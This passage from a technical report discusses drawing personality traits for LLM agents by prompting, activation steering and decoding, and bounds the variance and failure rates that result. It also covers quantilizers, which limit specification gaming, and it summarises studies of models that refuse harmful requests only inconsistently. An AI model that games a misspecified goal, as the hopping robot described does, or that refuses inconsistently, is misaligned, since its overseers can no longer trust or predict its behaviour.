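*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three ways an agent's behaviour changed as steering grew stronger. The effect on autonomy and deference grew steadily until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths, then settled into a new, stable pattern at high ones. Steering for persistence or attitude to risk stopped the agent from asking the user questions, but no other behaviour replaced them. Neither a steering vector's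 length nor its accuracy in predicting the trait indicated which of these patterns it would produce, so a developer has to measure the effect of each vector.

The most favourable results come from Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They measured steering strength in units of half the distance between the model's average activations for a trait and for its opposite, and increased it until a classifier judged the text no longer fluent. Up to the best setting they found, the expressed trait rose almost linearly with strength, and fluency fell little. This fits the inverted U, because stopping when fluency fails keeps the search on the rising side of the curve.

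In open-ended writing, the best steering method tested beat an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models, and combining the two beat either alone in 13. But steering one Big Five trait also changed others, in patterns that differ from those found in people. A developer who draws firmness and warmth independently could therefore still get agents whose warmth depends on their firmness.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, correct for the shape of the curve by measuring it first. They shift the activations with a small trained network instead of a fixed vector, and the strength of the shift is again a single number. They measure the expressed trait at several strengths on ten questions and fit a curve that never falls. For any requested score, they read off the lowest strength that reaches it, then test that strength on ten new questions. When they requested sycophancy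 scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from Qwen3-8B, the averages on the new questions were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

Across seven traits, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points out of 100, depending on the model. This average includes only the targets the method could reach, which were 22 of 28 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Gemma had the smallest error but also the most targets out of reach. With a similar calibration, the refund shop could make a drawn 6 produce an expressed 6 on average, but individual replies would still vary. The shop would also have to repeat the measurements whenever the network changed, as Jin and colleagues do.

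### Interpolating between two opposed prompts

A developer can also write one prompt for each end of a trait and blend the model's output under the two. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, tested two ways of doing this. At each step the model computes its next-token probabilities twice, once with prompt A and once with prompt B. Mixture decoding takes a weighted average:

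P′ = λP_A + (1 − λ)P_B

At λ = 1 the agent follows prompt A, and at λ = 0 it follows prompt B. Contrastive decoding starts from prompt A and scales the difference between the two:

P′ = softmax(ℓ_A + λ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B))

Yeh and colleagues write this formula with probabilities, but it works as intended only with the model's raw token scores, written here as ℓ. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities. At λ = 0 the agent follows prompt A, at λ = −1 it follows prompt B, and outside that range the formula exaggerates the difference between them.

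In tests with a personality questionnaire, contrastive decoding changed the scores gradually, while mixture decoding tended to make them jump between extremes. An invented example suggests why. Suppose the agent can refuse a claim, offer a partial refund or approve it in full. The firm prompt gives these options probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the lenient prompt gives 1, 9 and 90 percent. An equal mixture gives 45.5, 9 and 45.5 percent, so the agent usually either refuses the claim or approves it in full. Contrastive decoding at λ = −0.5 gives about 34, 32 and 34 percent. The partial refund is more likely than under the mixture because neither prompt makes it very unlikely.

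The contrastive scale is still hard to interpret. Its useful range on the questionnaire was −10 to 0, and by the formula, nine-tenths of that range lies beyond prompt B rather than between the two prompts.

Yeh and colleagues also tested contrastive decoding with the dictator game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. As λ increased from −30 to 30, the model gave more money if the prompts described honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.74) or agreeableness (0.49). Emotionality had almost no effect. The order of the three traits matches human studies. The correlations don't show whether gifts rose evenly with λ. The experiments varied one trait at a time, so they don't show whether blending several at once would cause side effects.

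### When words and choices diverge

In economic games, an agent's choice is a sum of money or a decision to cooperate, so researchers can compare what the agent does with how it sounds. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B and used them to steer the model as it played. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic or forgiving each reply was and recorded the choice.

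In the dictator game, the unsteered model gave away $15 on average. When steered towards altruism at a strength of 3, it gave $55, more than an even split. Steering away from altruism made it slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but below that its offers rose again. An agent that drew a very low altruism level could therefore be more generous than one that drew a moderately low level. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model.

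Ratings and choices could change by very different amounts. In a game where the model had previously cost the other player $100 and could now make amends with a payment, increasing the altruism strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

Stronger steering towards forgiveness made the model's replies sound more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. In one game, the model chose how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it before. Under stronger steering, it wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as highly forgiving, but sent only about $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, its replies were more likely to express sympathy for the partner and point out what it might gain by investing. Its choices also became less forgiving under steering in a game about costly punishment and in one about choosing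 partners.

The study tested only one small model in one-off games. The judge that rated the replies had also helped select the examples used to build the vectors, so its bias could explain a high rating, though not a smaller payment. For the refund shop, the risk is that a test of the agent's tone would show firmness rising with the drawn level while the agent refused refunds no more often, or even less often.

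### How context changes the curve

The response curve can be steep in one kind of conversation and flat in another. Besides the refund dispute and the artwork-ranking task described earlier, Han and colleagues tested their agents in small talk and in comforting someone. In a language-model judge's ratings, agents with high and low trait levels differed most clearly in small talk and the ranking task. They differed less in the dispute and the comforting task, where the situation may leave less room for personality.

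Agreement rates also depended on the task. Extraverted agents reached agreement in 80 percent of ranking tasks and introverted agents in 40 percent. In the refund dispute, the rates were 10 percent for extraverted agents and 20 percent for introverted ones. Each condition had so few conversations that this reversal may come from a single one. The data are therefore better evidence that extraversion had less effect in the dispute than that its effect reversed.

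Word counts did not show this dependence on context. On a standard scale of positive emotional language, agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 in every setting, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. A developer who measured only vocabulary would see nearly the same curve in all four settings, even though agreeable agents settled far more of the ranking tasks than of the disputes.

Text in the prompt can also weaken or cancel steering. Frising and Balcells asked their steered model to pick the five statements that best suited it from a list of ten, half of them extraverted and half introverted. As the steering strength increased, its choices shifted from introverted to extraverted in sudden, unevenly spaced steps. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. It had little effect on open-ended answers either, although these are harder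 to score.

By contrast, *Belief Dynamics* found that steering and examples in the prompt affect behaviour jointly, and Blas and colleagues got their best results by combining a prompt with steering. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Frising and Balcells applied the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while Blas and colleagues applied it throughout the reply and steered in the same direction as their prompt.

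The effect of steering a model also depends on the character it is already playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the model chose between pairs of tasks while researchers steered it towards one of them. When both tasks were harmless, steering raised the chance of choosing that task to only about 50 percent for the default assistant, but to more than 70 percent when the model was playing an evil character.

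### From a narrow draw to a wide range of behaviour

An invented response curve for the refund agent shows how these shapes can change a narrow distribution. Suppose the program rounds each drawn firmness to the nearest whole number before putting it in the prompt. The shop then measures expressed firmness on the same 0-to-10 scale, testing the agent separately with calm and angry customers.

| Drawn firmness | Share of conversations | Expressed firmness, calm customer | Expressed firmness, angry customer |
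|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 3.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 4.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 24.2% | 4.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 38.4% | 5.0 | 5 |
| 6 | 24.2% | 5.5 | 8 |
| 7 | 6.1% | 6.0 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.5% | 6.5 | 6 |

The drawn levels have a standard deviation of about 1. With calm customers, the curve relating drawn level to expressed firmness is shallow, so expressed firmness has a standard deviation of only 0.5. With angry customers, the curve is steep around the middle, where most draws fall, and the standard deviation is 2.5. About 30 percent of angry customers meet an agent with an expressed firmness of 8 or more, although only 0.5 percent of draws are that high. A known limit on the curve's steepness would also limit this spread.

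The average expressed firmness is about 5 for both groups, so a shop that tracked only averages would not notice the difference. The table leaves out variation between conversations at the same level, which would widen both distributions.

With angry customers, expressed firmness falls from 9 at level 7 to 6 at level 8, the highest level. If the shop tested only the lowest and highest levels, it would measure 1 and 6 and miss the firmest agents. Discarding draws of 8 would not make the agent any less firm. If a curve only rises, testing its two ends is enough to find the lowest and highest averages, but the shop cannot assume this without measuring the levels in between.

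The overall spread also depends on the mix of customers. If half of them are angry, the standard deviation across all conversations is about 1.8. A batch of faulty phones that angered most of the shop's customers would raise it without changing the personality distribution.

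## What the distribution's parameters bound, and what they do not

The shop's declared mean, standard deviation and range limit the refund agent's behaviour in some ways, but every limit depends on an assumption, and limiting spread does not limit failures. The refund agent's rates are made up, so all the figures for it are calculated rather than measured.

### Variance within and between personalities

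The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, which is the square of the standard deviation. The law of total variance splits the variance of an agent's behaviour into two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | T)] + Var(E[X | T])

As before, T is the drawn trait level and X is the expressed trait or action. The within-personality variance, E[Var(X | T)], is the variance among conversations that share a trait level, averaged over the levels. The between-personality variance, Var(E[X | T]), measures how far apart the averages at different levels are. The law holds whenever the variance of X is finite, because a conversation's deviation from the overall mean is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, its deviation from the average at its own level and that average's deviation from the overall mean.

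In the earlier example of late claims, the refusal rates are 10, 20 and 60 percent in the low, middle and high firmness bands. If a refusal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a band with refusal rate p has variance p(1 − p), which gives 0.09, 0.16 and 0.24. The within-personality variance is the average of these, weighted by the bands' shares of conversations (16, 68 and 16 percent), or 0.1616. The between-personality variance is 0.0249, which brings the total to 0.1865, so differences in firmness account for about 13 percent of the variance in refusals.

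If the shop sets the standard deviation of firmness to zero, the between-personality variance disappears. The within-personality variance remains, and the distribution affects it only by determining which firmness levels occur. An agent fixed at a firmness of 5 has a variance of 0.16, slightly less than the agent with random firmness. An agent fixed at 7 has a higher variance than the random agent, 0.24. Although its personality never changes, a single refusal is harder to predict, because its refusal rate of 60 percent is closer to 50 percent than the random agent's rate of 25 percent.

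The within-personality variance includes both token sampling and everything that differs between customers. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measured how much a complaint's wording can affect the remedy that automated systems choose. When one system, Jev, scored the same text twice, an average of 2.1 percent of the probability moved between remedies. Reversing the order of the options moved 5.8 percent, and paraphrasing the complaint moved about 9 percent.

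The study also broke down the variance in Jev's probability of awarding money for a given complaint. The choice between two language models to rewrite the complaint accounted for 47 percent, and option order and random noise together accounted for 12 percent. The complainant's persona accounted for 1.6 percent, counting the effects that appeared in both models' rewrites. Most of the remaining 39 percent came from paraphrasing, though that remainder could include further persona effects. None of this variance comes from the personality of the system making the decision, so narrowing the firmness distribution would not reduce it.

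In other experiments, the agent's persona explained far more of the variance. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned models personas of different intensities and ran many separate conversations. The assigned persona explained 92.3 percent of the variance in the models' self-ratings and 89.5 percent in observers' ratings. Differences between conversations under identical conditions explained about 7 percent in both sets of ratings, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 1 percent.

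Such a percentage depends on how far apart the personas are. If the personas in that experiment had been a fifth as far apart, and the other variance had stayed the same, their share of the variance in the self-ratings would have fallen from 92 percent to about a third. *EigenBench* (2025) uses the law of total variance to separate the effect of the model from that of its persona on scores for how well models' behaviour fits a set of values. It gives every pairing of model and persona equal weight, so its percentages also depend on which pairings the researchers chose. The refund shop would have to weight its firmness levels by how often the program draws them.

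### Limits from the range and from the response curve

A trait level that always falls in a range of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, whatever the shape of its distribution. Every value is within w/2 of the range's midpoint, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most w²/4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it can't be larger than this because the mean is the point that minimizes average squared distance. *The Efron-Stein Inequality* reaches the same result by shifting and rescaling the range to run from −1 to 1, where no square exceeds 1.

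The refund agent's firmness lies between 2 and 8, so its standard deviation is at most 3. Only a program that chose 2 half the time and 8 the other half would reach that maximum. The actual standard deviation is 0.99, slightly below the declared 1 because the program discards the most extreme draws.

This limit applies to the number in the prompt. In the invented response curve for angry customers, draws between 2 and 8 produced an average expressed firmness from 1 to 9. Expressed firmness is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, but that only limits its standard deviation to 5.

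A tighter limit on behaviour requires knowing how steep the response curve is. Suppose that, in a given context, a change of one unit in the trait level never changes the average behaviour by more than L. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz and L its Lipschitz constant. The between-personality variance in that context is then at most L² times the variance of the trait:

Var(g(T, c)) ≤ L² × Var(T)

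*Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (2025) proves this by comparing two independent draws. The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent copies of it. The behaviours at two levels differ by at most L times the difference between the levels, so squaring and averaging both differences gives the result.

With calm customers, expressed firmness rose by 0.5 for each one-point increase in the drawn level. The drawn levels, once rounded to whole numbers, have a standard deviation of 1.03, so the standard deviation of average expressed firmness can be at most 0.52. Because the relationship is linear, the actual standard deviation equals this limit. With angry customers, average expressed firmness changed by up to 3 points between adjacent drawn levels, so the limit is 3.1, while the actual standard deviation was 2.5.

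The rule gives no limit where the curve jumps. In the late-claim example, the refusal rate jumps from 20 to 60 percent as firmness passes 6, so two draws with almost the same firmness can have refusal rates 40 points apart, and no finite L is large enough. The shop could instead use the range of its refusal rates to limit their variance. The rates lie between 10 and 60 percent, so their variance is at most 0.5²/4, or 0.0625, compared with the actual 0.0249.

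In the experiments with steering and opposed prompts, response curves jumped and reversed, so the shop can't assume a value for L. If it rounds firmness to whole numbers, it can test all seven levels and find the largest change in response between neighbouring levels. It would still have to repeat the tests for each important kind of customer.

If the program draws several traits independently, their contributions to the bound on the variance add up. *Variance of Lipschitz functions* proves a general version for any number of independent variables. Suppose expressed firmness changes by at most 1 for each point of drawn firmness and by at most 0.5 for each point of drawn warmth, and both draws have a standard deviation of 1. The between-personality variance is then at most 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so the standard deviation is at most about 1.12. If the program made warmth fall whenever firmness rose,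 the two effects could reinforce each other and the standard deviation could reach 1.5. A developer who copies the correlations between real people's traits to make a simulated population realistic therefore can't use this sum.

### How likely an extreme draw is

A normal distribution puts only 0.00135 of its probability more than three standard deviations above the mean, or about 1 draw in 740. For the refund agent that means a firmness above 8, which the program discards anyway. The figure depends on the bell shape. Someone who knows only the mean and standard deviation has to use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance:

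P(T ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and k is the number of standard deviations. At k = 3 the limit is 0.1, which is 74 times the figure for a normal distribution. The proof shifts the trait level by a constant, squares the result, and uses the fact that a nonnegative quantity can't often be far above its average. Choosing the constant that makes the limit tightest gives the formula.

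A distribution can reach this limit. Suppose the program gives one customer in ten a firmness of exactly 8, the highest possible, and everyone else 4⅔. The mean is 5, the standard deviation is 1 and every value lies between 2 and 8, which matches all three of the shop's declared numbers. An inspector who received those numbers without the words "normal distribution" could not tell this program from one that samples from a normal distribution.

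Knowing part of the distribution's shape tightens the limit. If the distribution has a single peak, at most 4.9 percent of it can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, counting both ends. That is about half of Cantelli's limit for one end alone, but still far above the figure for a normal distribution.

The shop can use the normal figure for the drawn level because it wrote the code that makes the draw. It could not do so if it asked the language model to pick the number, because models followed requested distributions badly in experiments by Gu, Zhao and their colleagues. The shop also cannot use the normal figure for expressed firmness, because a curved or jumping response turns a bell-shaped draw into some other shape. Without measurements of that shape, only a general limit such as Cantelli's applies.

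### Moving from a tested distribution to a new one

Developers often change a distribution after testing it. Suppose the shop has measured a failure rate with one firmness distribution, p, and wants to switch to another, q. If q is never more than c times as dense as p at any trait level, the new failure rate is at most c times the old one:

if q(t) ≤ c × p(t) for every t, then ∫ f(t) q(t) dt ≤ c × ∫ f(t) p(t) dt

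Here f(t) is the failure rate at level t. Because f(t) is never negative, multiplying both sides of the condition by it preserves the inequality at every level, and so does summing over the levels. The shop doesn't need to know f, but f must stay the same. A new model, a reworded prompt or angrier customers would change f.

If the shop lowers the top of the range from 8 to 7 and redraws anything higher, it keeps 97.9 percent of the old distribution. Each remaining level becomes 1/0.979, or about 1.02, times as likely, so the failure rate can rise by at most about 2 percent. If the shop instead keeps the range and changes the standard deviation in its program from 1 to 2, levels near 8 become almost 17 times as likely, so the failure rate could be up to about 17 times as high.

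A narrower distribution can also raise the failure rate. With a standard deviation of 0.5, firmness levels near 5 become twice as likely as before, so the rate could nearly double if most failures happened at those levels. The inequality gives no limit if the new distribution reaches levels that the old one never produced, such as 9. It also gives no limit if the shop replaces every draw above 7 with exactly 7 instead of drawing again, because about 2 percent of conversations then fall on a single level that had zero probability under the old continuous distribution.

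In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same inequality to limit the risk from agents that pursue a badly specified goal. Her quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top few percent. A quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent makes each of those actions ten times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so its expected harm is at most ten times that distribution's, or 100 times if it uses the top 1 percent.

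*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that this guarantee holds when the stated goal can overestimate an action's true value by any amount but underestimate it only to a limited degree. If it can also underestimate value without limit, the guarantee fails, because huge benefits among the discarded actions could offset huge harms among the chosen ones and make the trusted distribution look harmless on average. A failure rate avoids this problem because no conversation has a negative chance of failing, but a satisfaction score would have it if delighted customers at low firmness offset furious ones at high firmness.

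Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated environments, two of them with deliberately misleading goals. One goal rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary agent trained on it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers outperformed agents trained purely on the stated goal in all three environments. Compared with imitating the human demonstrations without ranking them, a quantilizer using the top 1 percent did clearly better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments, including the only one where the guarantee applied. The guarantee limits how bad the results can be but does not ensure an improvement.

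*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where the trusted distribution comes from and how anyone would estimate its expected cost. It also warns that narrowing the selection may appear to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. The refund shop has a partial answer because it has tested its trusted distribution, but the limit on the new failure rate is only as reliable as that test.

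MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The factor c can compound when an agent repeatedly redraws its personality. If a new distribution is up to twice as dense as the tested one and the agent redraws its firmness for each of ten replies, a sequence of ten firmness levels can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. This compounded factor applies to failures that depend on the whole conversation, such as gradually wearing down a customer.

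A developer with records from the tested distribution can estimate the new failure rate more accurately than by multiplying by the largest factor. The developer weights each recorded failure by how many times as likely its trait level is under the new distribution, then takes the weighted average. If the standard deviation changes from 1 to 2, a failure at a firmness of 7.5 counts six times, and one at 5 counts 0.58 times. But a developer who tries many candidate distributions and keeps the boldest one that seems safe will tend to pick one whose estimated failure rate happens to be too low.

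*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for that bias. A policy here is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each context. The method starts with one policy known to be safe and another that is optimised for performance but untested. The developer sets the highest acceptable risk, and the method uses data from the safe policy to choose a cap on how much more likely any action may become than under the safe policy. It tries low caps first, then higher ones, and stops before the estimated risk plus a safety margin exceeds the developer's limit. During use, rejection sampling discards some of the optimised policy's proposed actions so that the rest respect the cap.

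The guarantee covers the expected risk and assumes the environment stays the same. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, on choosing which data to collect and on designing biological molecules. In the design task, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved performance, because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that couldn't work. Prinster and colleagues applied the cap to actions, but the weighting is the same for trait levels, and the refund shop knows both densities exactly.

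### A small variance does not mean a low failure rate

Suppose the refund agent wrongly denies a valid refund in 1 conversation in 100 when its firmness is above 7, and in 1 in 100,000 otherwise. The program draws a firmness above 7 in 2.15 percent of conversations, so the overall failure rate is

0.0215 × 0.01 + 0.9785 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.000224

or about 1 in 4,500. The table repeats the calculation for other distributions, giving the standard deviation of the levels the agent actually receives.

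| How the shop sets firmness | Actual standard deviation | Share above 7 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 5, declared standard deviation 1, range 2 to 8 | 0.99 | 2.1% | 1 in 4,500 |
| The same, with declared standard deviation 2 | 1.49 | 10.6% | 1 in 935 |
| The same as the first row, with the range cut at 7 | 0.93 | 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 1, least favourable shape | 1.00 | 20% | 1 in 500 |
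| Always 7.5 | 0 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Doubling the declared standard deviation makes failures almost five times as common, so a wider spread can be worse within one family of distributions. However, cutting the range at 7 reduces the actual standard deviation by only about 5 percent but the failure rate by a factor of 22. An agent whose firmness is always 7.5 has no variance in its trait level, and it fails 45 times as often as the agent in the first row.

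The fourth row shows how much the bound on failures depends on knowing that the distribution is normal. By Cantelli's inequality, up to a fifth of draws can lie at least two standard deviations above the mean, and a distribution with one-fifth of its weight just above 7 and the rest near 4.5 can come arbitrarily close to that limit. A shop that declared only the distribution's mean, standard deviation and range could therefore promise no better than about 1 failure in 500, nine times the rate under the normal distribution.

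For the switch to a standard deviation of 2, the density inequality limits the rise in the failure rate to a factor of 17, which gives a rate of at most about 1 in 265. The calculated rate is 1 in 935, well below that limit. For the cut at 7, the inequality allows a rise of up to 2 percent, but the rate fell sharply. The inequality can't predict this fall because it doesn't depend on where the failures happen.

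Splitting the variance can be even more misleading when failures are rare. If a failed conversation counts as 1 and a successful one as 0, firmness explains less than 1 percent of the variance in that outcome, because even the firmest agents usually succeed. But about 96 percent of the failures occur in conversations where firmness is above 7. A shop that looked only at the variance explained might decide that firmness hardly matters and keep allowing the draws that cause nearly all the failures.

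The cut at 7 works so well because the failure rate in the example jumps at exactly that point. If it jumped at 6.5, the cut would leave many of the dangerous draws. The shop has to test each level to learn where failures rise, and estimating a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 with confidence takes a very large number of conversations.

### One draw per deployment or one per conversation

The timing of the draw changes how failures cluster but not their average rate, which is 1 in 4,500. If 1,000 shops each install the agent and handle 10,000 conversations, the expected total is about 2,240 failures regardless of when the draw happens.

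If every agent redraws its firmness for each conversation, each shop averages about two failures, and only 11 percent of shops have none. If each agent draws its firmness once and keeps it, about 21 of the 1,000 shops have an agent with a firmness above 7. Those shops average 100 failures each and account for about 2,150 of the total. The other 979 average 0.1 each, so about 89 percent of all shops have none.

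The number of failures at one shop has a standard deviation of about 1.5 when a personality is drawn for every conversation, and 14.6 when one is drawn for the whole deployment. The law of total variance accounts for the difference. With a single draw, the within-personality variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of conversations, but the between-personality variance grows with its square, because a bad draw affects every conversation. Firmness therefore explains 99 percent of the variance in a deployment's total, although it explains less than 1 percent of the variance in the outcome of one conversation.

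A shop that draws once per deployment could therefore test its installed agent in 10,000 conversations, find no failures, and learn very little about the next installation, which will get a new draw. But it can easily read the firmness level before the first customer arrives and draw again if the number is above 7, a precaution that isn't available to a shop that draws for each conversation.

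## How much behaviour varies, and whether varied means unpredictable

The refund agent's refusal rates are invented, but researchers have measured variation in real models by reordering a questionnaire, rewording a prompt, changing the seed or running the same task again. Few of these experiments draw a personality at random, so most measure the variation an agent has before a developer adds any.

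### Personality tests in 250 orders

For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers to personality questionnaires. Their test framework, PERSIST, uses a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model rates each statement from 1 to 5, one at a time, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The researchers repeated this with the statements in 250 random orders and calculated the standard deviation of the answers to each statement.

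Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), the standard deviation was above 0.3. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five score averages eight to ten statements, so if the answers shifted independently, the score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. It would vary more if an early answer shifted several later ones in the same direction.

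Chance played almost no part in the variation PERSIST found, because most runs used temperature 0 and the same starting seed. The variation came from the order and wording of the statements. Order matters because each answer becomes part of the context for the next, so it has no effect if the software removes earlier answers. PERSIST therefore mainly measures sensitivity to context, and someone who knew the order could rerun the test and expect nearly the same answers.

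The paper's abstract gives 25 open-source models with up to 685 billion parameters, but its method section lists 29 with up to 671 billion, including two Claude models that are not open. Six of the 29 were used only in an experiment on reasoning. Only four of the other 23 have at least 50 billion parameters, so the findings about large models are based on a small sample.

Larger models gave steadier answers. Tosato and colleagues warn that this may partly be a ceiling effect, because larger models also give more extreme answers, and a model that nearly always picks 5 has little room to vary. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made the four large models steadier but the 19 smaller ones more variable. Paraphrasing the statements increased variation significantly only in the large models. Answers varied about as much as before when the researchers replaced statements that make little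 sense for a machine, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects".

Letting a model reason in writing before it answered generally made its answers less consistent, even though most of the models then assigned a higher probability to the answer they gave. Token sampling also contributed to the inconsistency, because the experiment used a temperature of 0.6. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and then answers in line with it. A high token probability therefore doesn't mean that another run would give the same answer.

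In PERSIST, the model itself played the personas, which included a helpful assistant, a teacher, a Buddhist monk and two based on psychiatric diagnoses, antisocial personality and schizophrenia. According to the abstract, misaligned personas varied more than the assistant, and Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may be a sign of misalignment. But the results section reports greater variability only for schizophrenia, and less for the monk. Disorganised thinking is a symptom of schizophrenia, so a model might answer inconsistently because it is playing the role well, which makes this result weak evidence for a link with misalignment.

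### Refusals that change with the seed

A different answer on a questionnaire harms nobody, but a different answer to a request for help with a crime might. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, using every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model judged whether each of the 20 responses refused, partly complied or complied. Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of responses that received the most common verdict:

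SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / 20

One request for copyrighted text produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. This gives an index of 0.55, where 1 means all the verdicts agree.

Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one verdict. A request counted if the verdict differed for even one of its 20 responses, and many of the changes involved partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share across models fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

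Some requests changed verdict when only the seed changed. This happened for about 13 to 24 percent of requests at temperature 1, and for 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Small differences in how the hardware does its calculations probably explain some of the changes at temperature 0, and the judge explains others. For 154 requests, one model, Qwen 2.5, wrote exactly the same response five times. The judge gave mixed verdicts on the identical responses to 9 of those requests, so it accounts for at least 9 of that model's 81 changes at temperature 0.

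The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. Among 112 requests about copyright, 89 percent had an index below 0.8, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern suggests that models are least consistent where the rule is unclear. The refund agent might vary more on late claims, which the policy leaves to the agent's discretion, than on claims that the policy settles.

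Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and he leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. He gave them no system instructions, so they had no assigned persona. The requests were direct, with none of the tricks people use to get around a refusal.

### The same task, run ten times

Agents can also take different actions when given the same question again. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required searching through documents, and ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. On average, the models took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. They answered 82 to 87 percent correctly on questions where they used at most two sequences, but only 41 to 65 percent where they used four or more.

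Hard questions probably cause both the variation and the errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between them remained for three of the models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four. Repeating a task can't reveal every error, because in 5.5 to 10 percent of tasks the model followed nearly the same path to a wrong answer every time.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the consistency of agents' choice of tools separately from the consistency of how they used them. Six models each ran 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. On scales where 1 means all runs matched, the order of tools scored 0.87, and the details passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

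Only variation in the choice of tools was linked to failure. Agents completed 90 percent of runs correctly where the tool sequences were most consistent, compared with 61 percent elsewhere. Differences in the details mostly didn't matter; for example, "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact. A test that compares the wording of replies could therefore show large variation in an agent that does the same thing every time. Behaviour varied most on vague tasks, as in Larsen's study.

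The agents in both studies had no assigned personality, so a developer who assigns one at random adds to the variation these studies found. Mehta also calculated that ranking models from one run each gets the order wrong 29 percent of the time, so single runs are a poor way to compare models.

### Persona, model or wording

Researchers find out where variation comes from by changing one thing at a time. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise by repeating one prompt with ten seeds, and sensitivity to wording by trying 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. When refusals leave too few answers to calculate a standard deviation, the study marks the noise as undefined so that refusals aren't mistaken for perfect stability.

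How much of the variance the persona explains depends heavily on the experiment. *Stable Personas* told models to show low, moderate or high levels of ADHD, then scored them on an ADHD questionnaire from 0 to 36. The assigned persona explained about 90 percent of the variance. The models themselves took on the personas, which described exactly what the questionnaire measured.

The moderate persona was the least stable, with a standard deviation of 4.0 in its self-ratings, compared with 1.5 for the low persona and 2.6 for the high one. The form of the prompt also mattered more at this level. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 when described in words and 15.1 when described with numerical ratings. For the high persona, numbers gave slightly higher scores than words. The analysis estimated a single effect of prompt form across all personas, so it averaged the 6-point gap at the moderate level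 with gaps of less than 2 points at the other two. That may help explain why prompt form seemed to account for less than 1 percent of the variance. The gap at the moderate level matters for the refund shop, which describes firmness with a number and draws mostly from the middle of the scale.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found that wording had much larger effects. They gave 13 small open models five personas taken from general descriptions of people. For each persona and question, they wrote 625 prompts with the same meaning, varying the answer labels and the wording of the persona, instructions and question. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so token sampling could not affect the results.

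Answers to two prompts with the same meaning differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or the answer labels, such as replacing 1 to 5 with a to e, usually had more effect than rewording the persona or the question. For many questions, all these changes together explained more of the variation than switching to a different persona did.

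The two studies' results could differ because Schwager and colleagues used smaller models, tried many more prompts and chose personas that may have little to do with the traits in the questionnaire. A developer can't assume that either result applies to a new agent, so the shop would have to reword its own instructions and measure the effect.

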